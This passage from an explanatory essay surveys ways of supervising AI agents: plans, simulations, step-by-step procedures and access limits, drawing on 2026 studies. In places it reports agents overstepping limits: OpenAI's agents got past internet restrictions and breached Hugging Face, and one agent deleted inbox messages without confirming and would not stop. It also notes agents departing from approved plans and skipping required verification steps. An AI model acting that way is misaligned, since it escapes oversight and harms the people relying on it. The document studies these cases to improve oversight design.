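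| 21 July | OpenAI announces that its models were responsible |
| 18 August | OpenAI announces a two-week pause in part of the training of its latest models |
| 26 August | OpenAI and outside investigators publish their reports |
| By 25 September | After an agent gets past internet restrictions, OpenAI pauses more of the work on its most capable models |

The date in May is OpenAI's, as reported in CyberScoop's *OpenAI*. Willison's *Now we have a timeline of the OpenAI accidental attack* gives the sequence from 16 to 20 July. It dates OpenAI's question to the 16th, while Fortune's *OpenAI publishes technical report on how its agents hacked Hugging Face* (2026) dates it to the 17th. The Record's *OpenAI models behind breach of Hugging Face systems, companies say* covers the two July announcements. Axios's *OpenAI to rewrite its safety rules post-Hugging Face* (2026) and the Press Trust of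 India's *OpenAI pauses training of top AI models after agent bypasses internet curbs* (2026) report the pauses.

According to OpenAI, the tests ran under controls designed to isolate the models from the internet. This was feedforward control, because OpenAI acted in advance on a general expectation that a model might reach systems outside the test. But it hadn't foreseen that the agents would get around the controls, and it described their behaviour as unexpected in its technical report. One of the outside investigators titled a blog post *The Hugging Face attack surprised me*.

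Seven days after the attack ended, OpenAI learned that the attackers were its own agents. By then Hugging Face had already stopped the activity on its own systems. OpenAI had noticed something wrong internally, but it needed Hugging Face's reply to connect the two events. An engineer who relies on alarms has a similar problem if the harm appears in somebody else's system, where she has no alarm.

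Understanding the agents' behaviour took even longer. Two staff members of METR, which evaluates AI systems, and one from the AI safety organisation Redwood Research spent six days at OpenAI studying it. Their report, *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (Wijk, Cotra and Greenblatt, 2026), came out more than six weeks after the attack ended.

The pauses resemble the engineer's stop button because OpenAI could order them without predicting what any agent would do next. They were also meant to prevent a repeat, so they don't show that OpenAI had lost the ability to plan. A dated list of events can't show which control mode OpenAI's staff were in.

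### When reacting is enough

For small jobs that a supervisor can undo, reacting may be the better policy, as it was for the engineer once she could reverse a fault within a minute. Much of the work people give agents is small and reversible. The median turn in Claude Code lasts about 45 seconds, and Anthropic estimates that 0.8% of the nearly one million actions it sampled were irreversible.

Small shares add up over long runs, however. If each action had an independent 0.8% chance of being irreversible, about a third of fifty-action runs would include at least one irreversible action. In practice these actions probably cluster in certain kinds of work, such as sending emails to customers, so the engineer can take precautions only there and react to everything else.

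People also react on purpose, to find out what they want or how something works. Several participants in Grunde-McLaughlin and colleagues' study changed their goal when they saw the first results, for example by adding dishes to an order after reading the menu. Requiring a complete plan beforehand would have prevented this. Stanton and colleagues call deliberate reactive control "explorative control". They recommend that designers support opportunistic work when it is unavoidable and keep people out of the scrambled mode as far as possible.

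In the week after the model changes, the engineer could do this by giving the agent ten old discount-code tasks on a copy of the system, watching each one, and following up whatever surprises her. She would be reacting to every result, but no customer would be affected and she could stop whenever she liked. By writing down which tasks reached the payment service, she would start a new record to forecast from. If she spent the week answering alarms on the live system instead, she might see just as many surprises but have no time to record them.

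## Showing or fixing the agent's course in advance

The engineer needs weeks to build a record of the new model's behaviour, and the record goes out of date when the company next replaces the model. Meanwhile, she can make the agent easier to predict. She can have it show a plan before it starts, or preview where its actions would lead. The agent still chooses its course, but she knows more about it in advance. She can also limit the agent's choices by releasing its instructions one step at a time or restricting what it can access.

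### A plan the supervisor can edit

*Magentic-UI* (Mozannar, Bansal and colleagues, 2025) describes how planning works in the browser agent that Grunde-McLaughlin and colleagues studied. If the task is unclear, the agent first asks the user a question. It then lists the steps it plans to take in ordinary language, and the user can edit them or ask for changes before pressing "Accept". If the agent gets stuck later, it writes a new plan and asks the user to approve it.

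Many coding agents have a similar plan mode. According to *Claude Code Complete User Handbook* (2026), Claude Code can read and explore in this mode but can't edit source code until the user approves the plan. Changes can still happen during planning, however. If the user has made it possible to bypass permissions in a terminal session, nothing blocks the commands the agent runs while planning. The permission prompts documented for its browser also don't cover clicks and typing.

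The handbook recommends that a plan name every file or system that will change, any effects outside the project, and a way to undo the work. *An Exploratory Study of Agent Plans for Agentic AI Coding Tools* (2026) examined plan files that open-source projects store with their code. The most common contents were the steps, the files and locations, and the tests. In the Swiss francs task, the engineer can use the list of files to predict whether the agent will change the payment service.

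A plan gives the supervisor detail and, above all, time, because she can read it when she likes before letting the agent start. But agents often depart from the plans they declare, and approving a plan may not bind the agent to it. In the design that *Building Effective AI Coding Agents for the Terminal* (2026) describes, an agent with an approved plan has access to all its tools and can draw up a revised plan if a test failure reveals a deeper problem.

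Supplying an agent with a plan does steer it, at least in its choice of tools. In *The Default Trap* (2026), supplied plans shifted agents' choices by 82 to 100 percentage points on simulated retail and airline tasks. They had no reliable effect on success, which changed by between −6.7 and +5.1 points, though the experiment was too small to rule out a meaningful gain or loss. Such plans might still be useful to an engineer who mainly wants to know what the agent will do.

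She could also reuse a plan that has worked before. Magentic-UI can turn a finished run into a saved plan, which the user can edit and run again. *On the Reliability of Computer Use Agents* (2026) tested a similar idea by running agents several times on a task, drawing a plan from their successes and failures, and running them again with it. The paper concludes that such guidance can make agents more reliable, but Claude's results became significantly worse. It suggests that a plan that doesn't match a reliable strategy can make an agent less stable. The engineer should therefore rehearse with a saved plan before she relies on it.

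### What people do with a plan

Mozannar and colleagues had 12 people try Magentic-UI. Seven edited a plan before the run, usually to add their own preferences. Four thought the agent followed its plans faithfully, while three complained that it ignored their changes.

They also tested the agent on 162 GAIA questions with a language model playing the user. When this simulated user had a human-written guide to each solution, the agent's success rate rose from 30.3% to 51.9%. But the simulated user could also help during the run, and it supplied the final answer in 18% of the tasks, so the test can't show how much the planning contributed.

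In *Plans Work in Mysterious Ways*, Kumar, Dutta and colleagues (2026) isolated planning more cleanly by having 24 people use a spreadsheet agent twice, once with a plan mode and once without.

| Average per task | With plan mode | Without |
|---|---|---|
| Time | 10.4 minutes | 8.8 minutes |
| Rounds of correction after the agent had edited the sheet | 1.4 | 2.2 |
| Share of new requirements that users stated only after the agent's edits | 10% | 35% |

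The finished spreadsheets were similar, but users told the agent more of what they wanted before it began, so they had less to correct afterwards. They gave most of this information through the agent's questions rather than the plan. Participants answered 88 of the 99 questions, but only ten of the 24 participants changed the first plan, and only two edited it directly. Fourteen still praised the ability to edit it.

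The tasks were short and almost all the participants were new to such agents, so the times are only a rough guide. If planning added the same 1.6 minutes to each of the engineer's 200 weekly changes, it would take 5.3 hours a week. She would do better to ask for plans only when a wrong guess would have serious consequences.

### When a plausible plan misleads

*Plan-Then-Execute* (He, Demartini and Gadiraju, 2025) tested whether people can tell a good plan from a bad one. In the study, 248 people supervised an assistant on six everyday tasks in a simulated environment. The assistant wrote a plan and then turned each main step into one action. Three of the plans were perfect and three had a flaw.

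Some participants could edit the plan, some could check and correct each action, some could do both, and some could do neither. All of them said whether they trusted the plan to produce a correct outcome. The table covers the 63 who could do neither and only watched.

| Task | Experts' rating of the plan (1 to 5) | People who trusted it | Correct results |
|---|---|---|---|
| Exchange currencies | 2 | 89% | 0% |
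| Repay a credit card | 3 | 79% | 78% |
| Book a television repair | 3 | 90% | 44% |
| Set alarms | 5 | 94% | 95% |
| Book flights | 5 | 87% | 98% |
| Plan a trip to Japan | 5 | 81% | 6% |

Trust hardly varied, while the results ranged from complete failure to near-complete success. People trusted the currency plan, which never worked, slightly more than the flight plan, which almost always worked. Across both groups that couldn't edit plans, people distrusted 13% of the flawed plans and 13% of the perfect ones. Their hit rate equalled their false-alarm rate, so their judgment didn't help predict which plans were flawed.

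In the currency task, the assistant had to buy euros and then sell dollars. The plan put both transactions in one step, and the assistant carried out only one. Participants had learned in a tutorial that each step becomes a single action, but someone who forgot the rule would find nothing wrong with the plan. In the trip task, the plan was sound, but the assistant usually chose an itinerary that didn't match the request, so even someone who read the plan perfectly would not have foreseen the failure.

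He and colleagues counted anyone who trusted a flawed plan as mistaken. This was harsh, because the assistant repaid the credit card correctly 78% of the time despite the flaw.

Editing the plans had mixed results. It raised the success rate on the currency task from zero to between 10% and 13%, but lowered it from about 92% to 79% on the alarm task, where the original plan was perfect. Experts rated the edited plans lower than the originals on four of the six tasks and higher on only one. Checking each action helped more consistently, raising success on the trip task from about 5% to 22%. Overall, the four groups succeeded between 47% and 56% of the time, and the differences could be due to chance.

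Participants who edited plans reported more mental effort, time pressure and frustration, and were less confident about the plans. Those who both edited and checked took about ten minutes longer than the planned half hour.

The assistant ran on GPT-3.5-turbo, a weak model by the standards of 2026, so its failure rates are weak evidence about current agents. The finding about people may hold for longer. A better model would write fewer flawed plans, but its flaws would be at least as hard to spot, and people would have more reason to stop looking. The engineer can protect herself by checking each plan for something specific. She may not be able to tell whether the francs plan is good, but she can check whether it mentions the payment service.

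Software can also prompt people to question a plan. *An Experimental Comparison of Cognitive Forcing Functions for Execution Plans* (2026) found that such prompts changed how people evaluated an AI's work. But it suggests that some prompts are too demanding for a quick review, such as those that ask people to imagine a different outcome and trace its consequences through the plan.

### Simulated consequences

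Software could trace the consequences of an agent's actions for the supervisor. *From Control to Foresight* (He and Lim, 2026) argues that a person who approves an agent's actions one by one controls each step without seeing where it leads. It proposes that the agent show several possible futures before committing to one.

Their example is a trip with a connecting flight. The agent suggests the cheapest connection, which has a one-hour stop, and a traveller who sees only this option might approve it. The proposed interface also shows her that connection's 30% risk of delay, a later flight that costs $50 more without that risk, and a route through another airport that she hadn't considered.

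A simulation would show a supervisor what may happen as a result of the agent's actions, not just the list of actions that a plan gives. It could also alert her to dangers she hadn't thought of. Its drawbacks depend on three design choices. Looking further ahead reveals more but adds uncertainty, showing more alternatives takes more of her attention, and simulating in more detail takes longer.

He and Lim present a proposal and report no experiment, so their paper does not show that people choose better with simulations or that agents can produce simulations good enough to help. They warn that a language model asked to imagine its own future may invent things, leave out important connections or be too optimistic.

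A wrong simulation does harm when it changes a decision. Suppose that missing the connection would cost the traveller $400 and the true risk of missing it is 30%. Her expected loss on the tight connection is $120, so she should pay $50 for the later flight, as she should whenever the risk is above 12.5%. If the simulation puts the risk at 20%, she still chooses correctly. If it puts the risk at 5%, she takes the tight connection and is $70 worse off on average. Without the simulation she might have made the same choice, but she might also have looked up how often the first flight is late.

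If the agent simulates its own work, the simulation can repeat the mistakes in its plan. If it has no information that the fraud check rejects francs, it will leave the rejection out of both, and the preview will show the engineer no problem. A rehearsal on a copy of the company's system is safer because the copy includes the real fraud check.

A live run may turn out differently from its rehearsal, so the harness could compare the two as the live run proceeds. *Executable World Models for ARC-AGI-3 in the Era of Coding Agents* (2026) describes an agent that works this way on ARC-AGI-3, a test made up of unfamiliar games. The agent writes a program that imitates the game and tries out a sequence of moves in it. As the agent plays the same moves in the real game, a checking program compares each predicted screen with the actual one and stops at the first difference. No human supervisor takes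 part, and the agent can bypass the checker because it also has direct access to the game.

The engineer's harness could likewise stop the agent as soon as it opened a file that it hadn't touched in rehearsal. This would combine a forecast with very prompt feedback. But if she compared every action with the rehearsal, the harness would stop most runs over harmless differences, so she should compare only the events that matter to her.

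For software, she can use an even simpler method. She lets the agent finish the francs task on the copy, tests the result, and releases that same change to customers without running the agent again. Variation between runs then doesn't matter. This doesn't work when the agent's actions can't be separated from their effects, as when it answers customers or negotiates with a supplier.

### A procedure released one step at a time

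A supervisor can write the plan and control the pace instead of asking the agent for its plan. Companies already have written procedures for much of their routine work, such as classifying dangerous goods or dealing with complaints. *One Step at a Time* (Schabert and Peters, 2026) compares two ways of giving such procedures to an agent. In one, the agent received the whole procedure at the start. In the other, a server released one step at a time, waiting for the agent to report what it had done before releasing the next. The text of the procedure was the same in both.

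They ran 15,475 trials with four models with public weights, from the small Ministral 3 8B to the much more capable Kimi K2.5. The tasks came from 13 business domains in the SOP-Bench test collection, and each model did each task once in each way. The agents' tools returned prepared answers instead of acting on real systems. The next table leaves out one domain that had too many branches to measure. In each pair, the first figure is for the whole procedure and the second is for single steps.

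| | Ministral 3 8B | DeepSeek V3.2 | GLM 5 | Kimi K2.5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Runs that followed the procedure | 76% → 95% | 86% → 97% | 92% → 99% | 95% → 99% |
| Correct answers without following it, as a share of all runs | 4.5% → 0.3% | 3.1% → 0.2% | 2.1% → 0.2% | 2.3% → 0.2% |
| Correct answers while following it | 61.0% → 67.5% | 78.6% → 79.0% | 84.8% → 82.0% | 85.5% → 83.8% |
| Change in all correct answers (percentage points) | +2.3 | −2.5 | −4.7 | −3.8 |
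| Runs on the most common path | 53% → 58% | 65% → 78% | 70% → 77% | 74% → 79% |

All four models followed the procedure more often when they received it one step at a time, and they almost stopped giving correct answers without doing the prescribed work. In a domain that involved checking business customers, agents given the whole procedure skipped the verification tools in 31% to 49% of the runs that produced correct answers. When they received single steps, the share was at most 8%. A supervisor who saw only the answers couldn't have told which customers the agent had checked.

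The three larger models gave fewer correct answers overall. The small model gave slightly more, although that increase could be due to chance. Its clearer gain was in correct answers reached by following the procedure. Schabert and Peters attribute this gain to the server working out the long procedure for the model, which had difficulty doing so from a single text. About two thirds of that gain came from answers the model had previously got right by a shortcut.

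A run counted as following the procedure if the agent used at least half of the expected tools, in any order and with any inputs. Under a stricter rule that requires every expected tool, the gain reverses for two models, with GLM 5 falling from 87% to 84% and Kimi K2.5 from 89% to 83%. Schabert and Peters consider the stricter figures unreliable because SOP-Bench doesn't list the tools that each task needs. Inferring the list from correct runs with one format, whole procedure or single steps, makes the other format look worse. The larger models were therefore less likely to skip the procedure entirely, but we don't know whether they completed it more often.

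Schabert and Peters write that releasing steps one at a time fixes the agent's path before the run. Their figures only partly support this. Even in runs that followed the procedure, a supervisor who predicted the most common sequence of tools would have been wrong 21% to 42% of the time. On simple checklists, though, the larger models became more regular, taking the same path in 97% to 100% of runs. GLM 5, for example, went from six different paths to one when classifying dangerous goods.

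On procedures with branches, different cases should lead to different actions, and only 21% to 37% of runs took the most common path. Each model did each task only once in each way, so the experiment also can't measure how much an agent would vary if it repeated the same case.

The effect on accuracy varied greatly between procedures. The table shows the change in correct answers that followed the procedure, averaged over the four models.

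| Domain | Change in percentage points |
|---|---|
| Detecting faked internet traffic | +39.8 |
| Patient intake | +13.3 |
| Dangerous goods | +3.1 |
| Customer service | −3.4 |
| Detecting referral abuse (second version) | −14.0 |
| Classifying videos | −21.6 |

The gains were largest where agents had often ignored the procedure. The largest losses were in procedures shaped like decision trees, where an agent needs to look ahead to choose the right branch and can't if it sees only one step at a time.

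An agent that sees only one step also can't notice that the procedure itself is wrong. In a pilot test of the customer-service procedure, the agents marked cases as "escalated" because that option came before "resolved". The step-by-step record showed where this happened, and another AI agent reordered the two options within a minute. This cut the accuracy lost by showing agents one step at a time from 14 points to 4. Such records can also help the engineer find the faulty step in her own procedure. They gave single steps an advantage in the experiment, however, because Schabert and Peters corrected the procedures using only these records, on the same tasks they later used for the comparison.

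Releasing the procedure to the agent step by step cost 2.1 to 2.9 times as much and took 2.2 to 2.8 times as long. For Kimi K2.5, the cost rose from about 2 cents a task to 4, which is trivial compared with a $100 review. The larger expense is the engineer's time spent writing a good procedure. In a separate test, Schabert and Peters rewrote the original procedures with exact tool names, thresholds and exceptions, and DeepSeek's accuracy rose from 61% to 83% without step-by-step release. But the clearer text also made it easier for the model to guess answers without using the tools.

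With a fixed procedure, the supervisor can know weeks ahead which steps the agent should take and in what order, but only for tasks that someone has written a procedure for.

### Limits on what the agent can touch

Limits rule out some actions but otherwise let the agent choose its own route. A block on edits to the fraud check will still hold next month, even if the tasks or the company's model have changed. It also covers plans the engineer did not foresee, unlike a record of past runs or a list of expected routes.

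Limits can also cap the damage. Suppose the agent may issue up to twenty refunds a day, each for no more than $50. The engineer can't predict who will get a refund or whether they will deserve it, but she knows mistaken refunds can't cost more than $1,000 a day. Before the agent starts, she can decide whether the company can afford that loss.

She gets this coverage by giving up most of the detail. She may know from a limit that payments are safe tonight, but not whether francs will work.

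Limits can still be cheaper than they look. In the cost calculation, two of the week's four bad changes involve payments, and each bad change costs $5,000. About 20 of the 200 changes touch the payment service. If the harness stops the agent at each of these until the engineer has reviewed it, the reviews cost $2,000 and the two remaining bad changes cost $10,000, for a total of $12,000 instead of $20,000 without the limit. A perfect forecast of which payment changes were bad would reduce the total to $10,200, so lacking that forecast costs her only $1,800 a week.

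The limit has to be part of the harness to work this way. Before instructing an agent, one developer quoted in *The Work Behind Delegation* (2026) writes a "change contract" listing "allowed files, expected behavior, and what it must not touch." If the contract is only text in the instructions, the agent may break it. *Do User-Authored Permission Policies Improve Protection Against AI Agent Overreach?* (Yan, 2026) mentions a safety researcher who told an agent to confirm before acting. The agent began deleting messages from her inbox anyway and didn't stop when she told it to.

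Magentic-UI enforces some limits in software. A user can list the websites the agent may visit, and the agent must ask before it goes anywhere else. The developers also sorted the agent's actions by whether the user could undo them. The agent never needs approval to scroll a page but always needs it to upload a file. For actions in between, such as clicking a button, a second language model decides whether the agent must ask.

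But people don't necessarily set limits when they have the chance. In Yan's experiment, 113 people without a software background supervised an agent through a simulated day of 18 actions, seven of which went beyond what the user had requested. One group approved or refused each action, and a second had a model review the actions. The third group wrote rules in advance, and could choose "allow", "ask" or "never" for each of four kinds of action: spending money, sending or publishing information, deleting something, and reading private information.

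Participants who set rules blocked about 40% of the unrequested actions, 20 percentage points less than those who judged every action and 14.5 points less than the model. They chose "ask" for 114 of their 140 rules, which postponed those decisions until the agent was waiting for an answer. In this group, 148 unrequested actions went ahead. Participants approved 133 of them when asked, and the other 15 ran automatically under an "allow" rule.

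This evidence concerns how people use rules and doesn't show that limits fail once someone sets them. A "never" rule would have stopped every action it covered. Participants may have avoided the rule because three of the four categories mixed actions the user needed with ones she hadn't requested. If the only available prohibition is "never delete anything", someone who wants the agent to clear out old newsletters has to choose "ask". The engineer has the same difficulty if she can only permit or forbid access to the whole payment service. Narrower limits could let the agent add a currency but not change how the service calculates a total.

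Limits written in everyday words raise another problem, since software has to recognise which actions they cover. Yan had a language model sort 100 unfamiliar tools from their descriptions, and it agreed with human reviewers on the main type of action for 90% of them. The test deliberately included ambiguous and dangerous tools, so the error rate in ordinary use may be lower. But a "never delete" rule won't stop deletions by a tool that the software has wrongly labelled as harmless.

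An agent may also do harm by combining actions that the limits allow. If the harness protects the fraud check but lets the agent add payment companies, the agent can send payments in francs through a company that doesn't use the check. And an agent may find a way around the barrier itself, as OpenAI's agents did in July 2026. The engineer can therefore be only as sure of the worst case as of the harness's security, and the worst case includes every result that the permitted actions could produce together.

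### What a fixed path costs

A supervisor who fixes the agent's path can lose some correct results, some discoveries and some kinds of work altogether. *One Step at a Time* measures the loss of correct results. The three larger models' accuracy fell by 2.5 to 4.7 percentage points on average, and by far more on some branching procedures.

Whether a fixed procedure is worth writing depends on how often the task recurs and how much the foresight saves. In the on-call example, knowing whether the agent would edit the payment service was worth $120 a task. Suppose a fixed procedure gives the engineer that knowledge, writing it costs $400, and each additional failed task costs $1,000 of her time. With Kimi K2.5's loss of 3.8 points, failures cost her another $38 a task, leaving a saving of $82, so the procedure pays for itself on the fifth task. If the loss is 14 points, as in detecting referral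 abuse, failures cost $140 a task and the procedure never pays for itself.

A supervisor who fixes the agent's course in advance gives up the agent's own ideas, just as if she rejected every unfamiliar plan. This protects her from the occasional harmful plan, but she can lose more than she gains if the damage is easy to undo. An agent whose mistakes are easy to reverse should therefore have more freedom than one that works on customer records.

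Accuracy figures don't measure the work that the engineer has to do herself to write a procedure. To write steps for the francs task, she would have to find out which parts of the software handle currencies and what each one needs, which is a large part of the work she wanted the agent to do. A procedure makes sense if the company adds a currency every month, but for a one-time task, writing the steps may take her longer than changing the code herself.

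Schabert and Peters connect this trade-off to research on human organisations, where strict checklists make work more consistent but leave workers less able to catch errors in the checklist. Companies don't give every employee a checklist for everything, and the engineer needn't script everything the agent does. For example, the harness can require the agent to copy a table before altering it but let it read files in any order.
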